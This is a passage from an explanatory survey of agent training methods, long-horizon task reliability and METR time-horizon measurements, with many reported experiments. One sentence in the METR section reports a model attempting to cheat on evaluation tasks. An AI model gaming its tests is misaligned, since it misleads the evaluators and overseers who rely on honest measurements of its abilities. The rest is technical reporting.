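where K is the number of rollouts. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets +1 and each failure gets −1/3. LOOP doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. It uses the same kind of clipped update, and it can make several updates from one batch of rollouts before collecting new ones. Because it doesn't need a second network to estimate how well a rollout is going, it keeps only one copy of the model in memory.

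Reinforcement learning on just 24 scenarios raised the model's success rate from 39.2% to 71.3%. GRPO, another RL algorithm, reached 58.0% with the same model. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 61.9% with prompting alone. The trained agent had learned to read the documentation before using an app, make fewer unwarranted assumptions, make up less information and recover from setbacks. A person could write most of this into a prompt in a few lines, but a model without this training might not follow the advice reliably over dozens of steps.

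The o1 agent hadn't collected notes from the training scenarios, so the experiment doesn't compare the trained agent with a fixed-weight agent that had also learned from them. The closest substitute is the result for the ACE playbook, which raised DeepSeek-V3.1's AppWorld average by 17 points. That is about half of LOOP's gain, but the two results used different models and ways of averaging.

Later training produced much higher scores with a smaller model. Pu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights to 86.9% on AppWorld's ordinary test tasks, more than 50 points above its score before training, and to 67.6% on a harder set. This was the top result on the public leaderboard in February 2026. Some systems built around larger closed models have higher reported scores, though under different test conditions.

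Pu and colleagues think that earlier RL runs levelled off because of how people trained the models, and they identify two causes. The first is a lack of useful groups. Chen and colleagues had left out the hardest tasks because these seemed to make training worse. With eight or fewer rollouts, a hard task usually gives no signal at all. When one rollout in a group of n does succeed, GRPO gives it an advantage of √(n − 1), so a single lucky run dominates the update. To get a useful group with probability τ, a task with success rate p needs roughly

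n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

rollouts, which is about 32 for p = 5% and τ = 80%. Pu and colleagues used large groups and kept the hardest tasks.

They call the second cause policy drift. An environment like AppWorld has few tasks, so the agent trains on the same ones repeatedly, and its behaviour can narrow until it stops exploring. To prevent this, Pu and colleagues penalised distance from the original model, used each batch of rollouts for only one update, and rewarded only complete solutions. They also gave the trained agent a larger interaction budget at test time than in training, which may account for part of the final score. Their results still suggest that a flat RL curve is as hard to interpret as a flat harness curve. In Nguyen and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the prompt optimizer stalled because it spread its attempts too thinly, and RL can stall for much the same reason.

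### Imitating RL without changing the weights

Two methods copy parts of RL while leaving the weights alone, and the researchers behind both report beating trained models.

The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, replaced the numerical advantage with a written one. The model attempts each problem five times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it summarises them, explains what separated the successes from the failures, and uses the explanation to add, change or delete entries in a list of lessons that it reads on later problems. The process takes three passes over 100 mathematics problems.

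The largest model the team used was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with 671 billion weights. The table shows its results alongside those for models with 32 billion weights. All the models had access to a code interpreter.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, ReAct | 80.0 | 67.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Training-Free GRPO | 82.7 | 73.3 | about $18 |
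| Qwen3-32B, ReAct | 29.1 | 19.5 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, Training-Free GRPO | 33.5 | 25.4 | about $4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReAct | 29.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, four training methods | 56.7–67.0 | 33.3–59.8 | about $10,000–20,000 |

DeepSeek beat every trained model with or without the list of lessons, so it is more informative to compare the two Qwen models, which started at nearly the same level on AIME 2024. The lessons added 4.4 points to one, and training added between 27 and 37 points to the other but cost thousands of times as much. The lessons are clearly the better choice for someone with $20 and access to a large model, but the table is no evidence that they can replace training for a given model.

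The lessons themselves did have some effect, since DeepSeek's scores didn't improve when it wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems. The gains were much smaller when DeepSeek didn't have the correct answers or made only one attempt per problem. On a web-search benchmark, the method raised DeepSeek's score from 63.2% to 67.8%. But on a subset of that benchmark, the score of the smaller model QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, which again suggests that a model must already be quite capable before written lessons help it.

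Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, went further and dispensed with written lessons. Their harness, JitRL, changes the probabilities of the model's actions directly. After each episode, a language model scores every step, and the harness stores the situation, the action and the total later reward, with distant rewards counting for less. When the agent reaches a similar situation, the harness looks up how well each possible action turned out before. It estimates the advantage of action a in situation s as

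Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s),

where V̂ is the average reward that followed similar situations and Q̂ is the average when the agent took action a in them. It then adds βÂ to the model's raw score for that action, where β sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose the average reward in similar situations was 0.4, and the average after opening the orders page in those situations was 0.7. The advantage is then 0.3. With β = 5, the raw score for opening the orders page rises by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of that action by about 4.5, other things equal. The harness sometimes adds a bonus for actions the agent has never tried, so that the agent keeps exploring.

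Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment exactly solves the standard RL problem of maximising the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The harness therefore makes the best use of its advantage estimates, but the estimates can still be poor because they depend on a language model's scores for individual steps and on whether the earlier situations were really similar.

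On WebArena, where Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted every task five times in a row, the average success rate was 35.6% without learning, 41.1% with Reflexion and about 47% with JitRL. Since the agent was retrying the same tasks, these results mostly measure how well it corrected its earlier mistakes. Li and colleagues also report that JitRL scored higher than WebRL, a web agent trained with RL, at less than a thirtieth of the cost. But WebRL is a trained Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, and JitRL ran on Gemini. As with the DeepSeek result, the difference may be due more to the underlying models than to how they learned.

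### Seven games and unreliable self-training

Training can also make an agent worse. *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance and others, tests both kinds of learning on seven text-based games. The agent first plays easier versions of each game and scores its own moves without seeing the true rewards. It can then keep the full transcripts in its context, write a summary, or train on its moves. The final tests use harder versions or stricter rules.

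The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by imitation rather than RL. They removed or corrected the moves it had scored poorly, then fine-tuned it to imitate those it had scored highly. They tested the model after each of 19 training rounds.

- In Trust Evolution, where the agent plays repeated rounds against opponents with different strategies, the score rose from 0 to a peak of 30. The average over the 19 rounds was only 8.7, so the peak isn't typical, but the score was above zero in 18 of them.
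- In Minesweeper, Tetris and a number game called Nullify, the score stayed at zero throughout.
- In Chess, the score was zero for most rounds and 0.07 at the end. In Snake, the model scored a single point in three rounds and returned to zero each time.
- In Plants vs. Zombies, the score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed at exactly 6 in every later one.

The same score 19 times in a row suggests that the first update pushed the model into one bad pattern that later rounds didn't change. The researchers name overfitting, the difference between the easy and strict games, and bad self-scoring as possible causes, but they didn't test these separately.

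Learning through the context was uneven too. On Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 gained an average of about 18 points over its starting level with full transcripts, but only about one point with summaries. In Chess, summaries worked far better than transcripts. Both results are noisy because they come from only three test games at each checkpoint. The researchers ran these context methods on seven closed models but not on Qwen3-8B, so S³Gym doesn't show which kind of learning suits a given model better.

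The agents often misjudged whether a move had earned anything. Across the seven closed models, their judgement agreed with the game 50% of the time in Chess and 67% in Trust Evolution. But periods of better judgement weren't followed by greater improvement, so poor judgement may not have been the main obstacle.

When training fails like this, developers can restore the earlier weights. But they can't easily remove one bad lesson and keep the rest, as they could by deleting an entry from a file of notes.

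### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Researchers have debated whether a model trained by RL stays ahead of the original when both get many attempts, the same test that Kim and colleagues applied to optimized harnesses. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

Pu and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025) and Szot and colleagues (2026) for the view that RL narrows what a model can do. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL, mainly on mathematics and coding problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. One would expect this if RL made the models favor their most successful approaches and abandon others that occasionally worked.

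In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported opposing evidence. They trained a small model with RL for much longer than usual, and it outperformed the original model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. Pu and colleagues also say that their AppWorld training expanded what the model could do. Pu and colleagues' explanation of earlier failures would account for some of the disagreement, since training that gets no signal from the hardest tasks can only improve the agent on tasks it already solves.

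The GRPO formula supports part of the sceptical view, because if the agent never succeeds at a task, every attempt gets zero advantage and the agent learns nothing directly from that task. But training on other tasks can make the first success possible, and the hard task then provides a training signal too. This depends on having tasks of intermediate difficulty and on the agent continuing to explore, which may be why runs of different lengths and designs have led to opposite conclusions.

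The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less sharp as tasks get longer. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row and the agent makes each one correctly half the time, it will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is only 12%. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 90%, the agent completes the whole task on 35% of single attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of decision. Results from single-answer mathematics problems may therefore understate how much an agent gains from greater reliability.

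## Why are long tasks hard, and how far does training help?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

The same formula gives the length at which success falls to one half. Setting pⁿ = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

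n = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p),

where the approximation works when p is close to 1. An agent with 99% reliability reaches even odds at about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% at about 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the second agent can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this that slowing progress on short benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks. (The evaluation organisation METR uses the same 50% threshold for its time horizons, but measures length in the time a skilled human needs.)

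Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They do better when they can repair mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none, except that the repairs take extra steps.

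In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, for example, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models tasks made of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step, the agent saw the tables produced so far and two candidate operations, and had to call the right one. A wrong call returned an error and did no damage, and the agent could make up to twice as many calls as the task needed.

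On the 16-step tasks, a model with 27 billion weights and no training on these workflows chose correctly 82% of the time after the fourth step. At that rate, it would get all twelve remaining choices right only about 9% of the time. The agent made at least one wrong call in every run but still completed 16 of 20 tasks. Retrying after a mistake is harder when the mistake deletes a file or sends an email.

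### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Agents do worse than the formula predicts when one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

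All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

That decline could come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that had a chosen error rate. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the researchers added errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for these large models. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue its context in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

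Qwen3 models in reasoning mode didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that RL had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than continue a text. Another is that the harness removes old reasoning from the context, so the model works out each turn afresh. A harness that kept only the latest turns in the context also let Gemma3 12B, which doesn't reason, continue for longer. This works so well only because the latest total is all the model needs.

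Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six without it. These are 2025 models. An agent with a code tool could do the sum in one line of code, but the task measures what the model can do unaided, which matters for steps that are hard to turn into a program.

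Similar failures occur in ordinary agent benchmarks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated transcripts of failed runs and estimated that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The ReAct agent that kept trying to wash a knife when it wasn't at the sink fits this description. But the estimates depend on the researchers' reading of the annotations, and an agent may repeat an action just because it can't find a better one.

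### What else gets harder as tasks get longer

A long enough task does not fit in the context window. A harness can summarise old material, drop it or move it to files, but it may remove something the agent needs later. Developers can also train the model on shortened histories, so that it learns to work with what remains.

Even when everything fits, the agent may lose track of which information matters now. On the 16-step table tasks, an 8-billion-weight model without special training completed 0 of 20 when it saw the contents of every table, but 16 of 20 when the harness showed only the tables needed for the next operation. A model trained on tasks of that length completed all 20 with every table visible. The harness result overstates what a harness could achieve unaided, because Nie and colleagues chose which tables to show by looking up the correct next operation.

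Agents may also discover mistakes late. A wrong setting at step 10 may not cause a failed test until step 200, by which time much of the later work depends on it. A harness can run tests more often, save points to return to, or hold back risky calls, as Recuris does. Training can teach a model to check its work and recover, as LOOP did in AppWorld. Telling a model to check itself is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to recalculate the running total at every turn. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

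Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit for the outcome, because GRPO applies a single advantage to more actions. A fixed-weight agent can name a cause in its reflections, but it often names the wrong one. Newer training methods compare different actions taken from the same state to assign credit more precisely.

More precise credit can't help if no rollout contains the right behaviour, as Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SERO*, point out. Their method restores the environment to a state the agent reached in training and lets an expert finish the task from there. The expert may use information that the agent can't see. The agent then learns to imitate the expert's actions, with the weight

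w_k = z_0 · z_1 · … · z_{k−1}

on action k, where z_j measures how likely the agent already was to choose the expert's action j. The first action has weight 1. If every z is 0.5, the second has weight 0.5 and the third 0.25. The agent therefore concentrates on the part of the solution it could plausibly reach, and learns from later actions as it improves. On ALFWorld, this worked better than imitating only the expert's first action. It requires an environment that developers can rewind and an expert that can solve the task, which is realistic for a simulated kitchen but rare in ordinary work.

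### Training also needs a way to reach success

RL that rewards only the final outcome needs some successes to learn from, and successes quickly become rare as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right half the time needs 51 attempts at a 5-step task to have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 1,650 attempts at a 10-step task.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, use this to build a simplified theory of training. In the theory, the usefulness of an update depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, which is proportional to N · s_h, where N is the number of rollouts and s_h is the chance of completing a task of h steps. Since s_h shrinks exponentially as h increases, N must grow exponentially to keep the ratio constant.

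A curriculum avoids this by starting with one-step tasks and adding a step once the agent has mastered the current length. To succeed on H steps at an overall rate c, the agent must get each new step right with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε ≈ −ln(c)/H. For a 50% success rate over 10 steps, this means about 93% per step. The agent then reaches each new step often enough to learn from it. The rollouts needed per update grow only in proportion to H, and the total number of rollouts grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Rewarding every correct step reduces the number of rollouts similarly, but someone has to supply those rewards.

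The proof assumes that the skill for each depth has its own weights and that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps. A real network shares weights across skills, so the theory gives good reason to expect a curriculum to help but doesn't guarantee this.

Motwani and colleagues also tested a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on chains of school mathematics problems, in which the answer to one problem became a number in the next. The table shows the percentage of chains with a correct final answer. The four training methods used equal compute.

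| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The curriculum was clearly the best method for chains. Training only on single problems improved the model's results on those but hardly helped on longer chains, which suggests that reliability on single steps is not enough. If errors were independent, the untrained model's 82.8% on one problem would give 68.5% on two, but it scored 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that carrying intermediate results forward is a separate skill. Some of the gap may instead arise because inserting an earlier answer can give a problem more awkward numbers.

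Even after the curriculum, the trained model solved only 9.8% of chains of five problems, whereas an accuracy of 86.0% per problem would give 47%. It still beat the original model on chains of six to eight problems, even with 128 attempts each, which supports the view that RL can extend what a model can do. But the test used a small model answering mathematics questions in a single response, without the tools and error messages that an agent can use to recover from mistakes.

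### Training on short tasks, testing on longer ones

Nie and colleagues tested whether skills learned on short tasks, which are easier to collect and learn from, carry over to longer ones. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate correct actions on 4-step table tasks. It then solved all 20 test tasks of that length, but only 5 of 20 with 8 steps and none of 20 with 16. The same model could learn the longer tasks when trained on tasks of matching length, solving all 20 with 8 steps and 17 of 20 with 16.

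Compounding errors can't fully explain this failure. Nie and colleagues also tested individual choices after making sure every earlier step was correct. On the 16-step tasks, the model trained on 4-step tasks chose correctly only 50.4% of the time after step four, about the same as guessing randomly between the two candidate operations.

The same model did much better when the harness showed only the contents of the tables needed next. It chose correctly 98.3% of the time after step four and solved 18 of 20 tasks. Part of the improvement came from the hint about which tables to use. In a separate control, the model solved 0 of 20 tasks with all the tables visible, 7 when the prompt also named the right ones, and 19 when the prompt named them and hid the contents of the others. Prompt length seems to matter less. On 8-step tasks, adding eight irrelevant tables made the prompt more than four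 times as long but lowered success only from 8 of 20 to 7.

Training in the easier view made the model dependent on it. Nie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on 16-step tasks with only the relevant contents visible. In all three training runs, the trained model solved 50 of 50 test tasks in that view and 0 of 50 with everything visible. A harness that simplifies the agent's view during training may therefore have to stay in place afterwards.

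In ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments, a 27-billion-weight model trained on short tasks completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones. Training on a mixture of lengths raised its agreement with the correct next action from 70% to 82%, but lowered overall completions from 46 to 27 out of 90. The long tasks also differed in kind from the short ones, so length may not be the only reason the model completed fewer of them. All of these experiments used imitation rather than RL, so the agents never practised recovering from their own mistakes.

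### Recovering from errors, and knowing when to stop

Longer demonstrations show a model how an expert recovers from mistakes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) measured the effect of length by training four versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate the same set of about 59,000 command-line runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. The runs were cut off after roughly 4,000 tokens for one version and 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 for the others. Each version then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

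| Training cutoff (tokens) | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Most of the improvement up to 12K came from runs in which the agent hit an error and recovered. Between 12K and 16K, the total stayed flat because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. For example, the 16K agent did better at modernising a Fortran build, which always fails at first. It succeeded seven times out of eight, compared with three for the 12K agent.

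On some tasks that the 8K agent already solved well, longer training made the agent persist too long. In a task that uses the Vim text editor, the 8K agent succeeded five times out of eight and took 13 steps on average, while the 16K agent succeeded three times and took 23. On a simple web-scraping task, the 8K agent succeeded all eight times and the 16K agent five times. The 16K agent often had a working script, then broke it or got stuck while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. Differences of one or two successes may be luck, but the 16K agent's successful runs were also longer on average than the 12K agent's.

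Dang and colleagues suggest that the later parts of runs contain useful behaviour but vary so much that they are harder to learn from a limited number of examples. Training in two stages worked better, first on the 8K versions and then on the longer runs whose later parts the 8K model assigned the highest probability. Keeping the top 75% of these runs and extending them to 16K raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. But two-stage training on all the long runs reached 123, so most of the gain seems to come from training on short runs first. This is consistent with the case for a curriculum, although the two-stage models also trained on the early parts of the long runs again.

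### Training for tasks that take hours

PaperBench tasks are much longer. An agent reads a machine-learning paper and tries to reproduce its code and experiments, and a judge model scores the result against a rubric. A run can include hundreds of model calls and last 12 hours. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-weight model for these tasks.

Liu and colleagues first had to create training data. An automated system collected papers from major conferences and wrote a rubric for each one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then attempted the tasks, and the team kept thousands of its better runs as examples to imitate.

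Most of these runs were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers split them into overlapping segments. Each segment begins with the task description and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of later work, so the model learns to continue a project from a shortened history. This stage raised the average PaperBench score from 38.6 to 55.9 and the average number of model turns from 115 to 733. Because it introduced both the Claude runs and the splitting, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the splitting.

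Liu and colleagues then trained the agent with RL. Waiting 12 hours for every rollout was impractical, so they stopped rollouts after two hours, then raised the limit to four hours and finally six. A judge model scored whatever code the agent had produced, so even unfinished work gave a usable reward. The researchers again split the rollouts into segments and compared each segment's score with the average, so credit within a segment was still shared equally. The PaperBench score rose to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage. The later stages also built on earlier training, so the longer time limits may not explain all of the improvement.

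KLong scored higher than the much larger Kimi K2 Thinking (51.3) but lower than its teacher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (69.8). Besides training the model's weights, Liu and colleagues improved the harness used in the final system. For instance, they made the agent read the whole paper and prevented it from ending the task early.

The benefit of RL was much smaller outside PaperBench. After RL, the number of tasks KLong solved rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on Terminal-Bench Hard, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on SEC-bench, a set of software security tasks. On MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, KLong gained a gold and a bronze medal but lost a bronze in another competition.

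## How much of the growth in task length came from models and how much from harnesses?

The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known chart of how long a task agents can handle. The 50% time horizon on that chart doubled about eight times, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. Developers improved both models and harnesses over those three years, so the growth could in principle come from either.

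### What the chart measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success from the human time t. One way to write the curve is

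P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the predicted success rate is one half. If b were 1, the agent would reach 80% on tasks a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

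*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months. The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

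Equal ratios of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for these systems as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so about three of the eight doublings were relatively easy.

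Newer models are harder to place on the same scale. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed in November as a larger update. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

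Growth on ordinary work may be slower too. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that agents inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The rest of this comparison therefore covers only growth on self-contained tasks that a program can score.

### Changing the model, then the harness

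Let h(θ, S) be the horizon of a model with weights θ in harness S, and let 0 and 1 stand for the old and new versions. The total growth, measured in logarithms, splits into two parts:

log h(θ₁, S₁) − log h(θ₀, S₀) = [log h(θ₁, S₀) − log h(θ₀, S₀)] + [log h(θ₁, S₁) − log h(θ₁, S₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from putting the new model in the old harness. The second is the further gain from giving the new model a new harness.

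METR's chart comes close to measuring the first bracket. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in the same harness, Modular, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR describes Modular as very similar to ReAct, and later used ReAct itself and Triframe, in which some calls to the model propose actions, others compare them, and only the best-rated action is carried out. So the harness didn't stay exactly the same, and METR picks a harness for each model after tests on a small set of development tasks. But a simple loop much like ReAct, which dates from 2022, was enough for most of the growth, so that growth must have come mainly from the models.

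The same design hides any benefit from better harnesses. Claude Code and Codex have elaborate prompts and to-do lists, and their developers optimized them for their own models, so one might expect them to extend the horizon considerably. In a note from February 2026, METR tested this with two models:

- With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. (A bootstrap redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the horizons, to estimate how much of a difference could be chance.)
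- With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of bootstrap samples.

Neither difference is statistically significant. METR had also tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without seeing major improvements.

Some of the failures seem to occur because Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on them as they work, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the results.

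To check whether a shortage of tokens could explain the result, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. The GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, but METR doubts that switching to it would more than double the horizon. The test isn't precise enough to exclude a moderate benefit, but even a doubling would be small compared with the eight doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

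The missing measurement is h(θ₀, S₁), the horizon of an old model in a new harness. If Claude Code had made GPT-4 much better, changing the harness first would assign more of the growth to harnesses than changing the model first would. If GPT-4 had been unable to follow Claude Code's instructions, changing the harness first would assign less to harnesses. The total growth is the same in either order, but the split is the same only if a harness multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, and experiments on other benchmarks suggest that it doesn't.

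### Which part of the model improved?

Models drove the trend, but agent training may not explain their improvement, because developers changed several things at once. They pretrained models on more and better text, trained them with RL on problems with checkable answers, trained them to use tools over many steps, and let them write long chains of thought before acting. METR's chart compares the finished models, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

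The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, and also to better reasoning and tool use. Chen and colleagues' RL training in AppWorld taught an agent to recover from setbacks, so agent training is a plausible cause. But larger models also lasted longer on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, which involved no agent training. RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes, and most of METR's tasks similarly have results that can be checked. Separating the causes would require comparing versions of one pretrained model with and without agent training, and with and without a chain of thought, all in the same harness.

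Test-time reasoning is also hard to classify as part of the model or the harness. The chain of thought is text in the context, as in ReAct, and a harness can limit its length. But in today's reasoning models, RL has shaped its content.

Harness improvements can also contribute to the trend through training. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic can train Claude with RL inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to fit Claude. A better harness would then produce better training rollouts, and part of the harness's benefit would appear on METR's chart as an improvement in the model.

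### Large differences with the same weights

Other experiments that hold the model fixed have found large effects from changing the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, which require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first harness was a plain ReAct agent. The second used the same model as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third made the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools, then carry out the plan from a fresh prompt.

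The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. It leaves out runs affected by a bug in calls to Anthropic's models.

| Model | GAIA Level 1 | GAIA Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. If the faulty runs count as wrong answers, this 28-point gap shrinks to 14. Noise alone would also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, so gaps of a few points mean little.

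Tools account for an unknown share of the 28 points. The ReAct agent had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The comparison between the two planning harnesses is cleaner because they had identical tools. Opus gained about as much over ReAct with either one. But a harness that helps one model can hurt another. Writing the whole plan first gave Gemini 86.0% on Level 2, against 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, while Haiku scored only 22.6% on Level 1 that way, the worst of its three results there.

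Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A reasoning model can plan and check its work in its chain of thought, so it may gain less from a harness that makes it do both. With reasoning off, the planning harnesses seemed to help agents recover from tool errors. On Level 2, agents that hit a tool error got the right answer 57% of the time with the planner, actor and rater and 51% with a plan written first, compared with 38% for ReAct. The planning agents also made fewer than half as many tool calls as the ReAct agents.

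Gundlach and colleagues studied a wider range of harnesses, using results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, replacing a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch would save about as much as two years of algorithmic progress.

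A regression on price and benchmark explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the harness improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

This conflicts less with METR's chart than it seems to. How much variation a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies in the sample. The leaderboard covers frontier models from a limited period, and models would probably explain a larger share of the variation if the sample reached back to GPT-3.5. Controlling for price also removes some of the difference between models, because stronger ones often cost more. Gundlach and colleagues caution that benchmark-specific harnesses may be overfitted, and that the data can't show how harnesses have improved over time.

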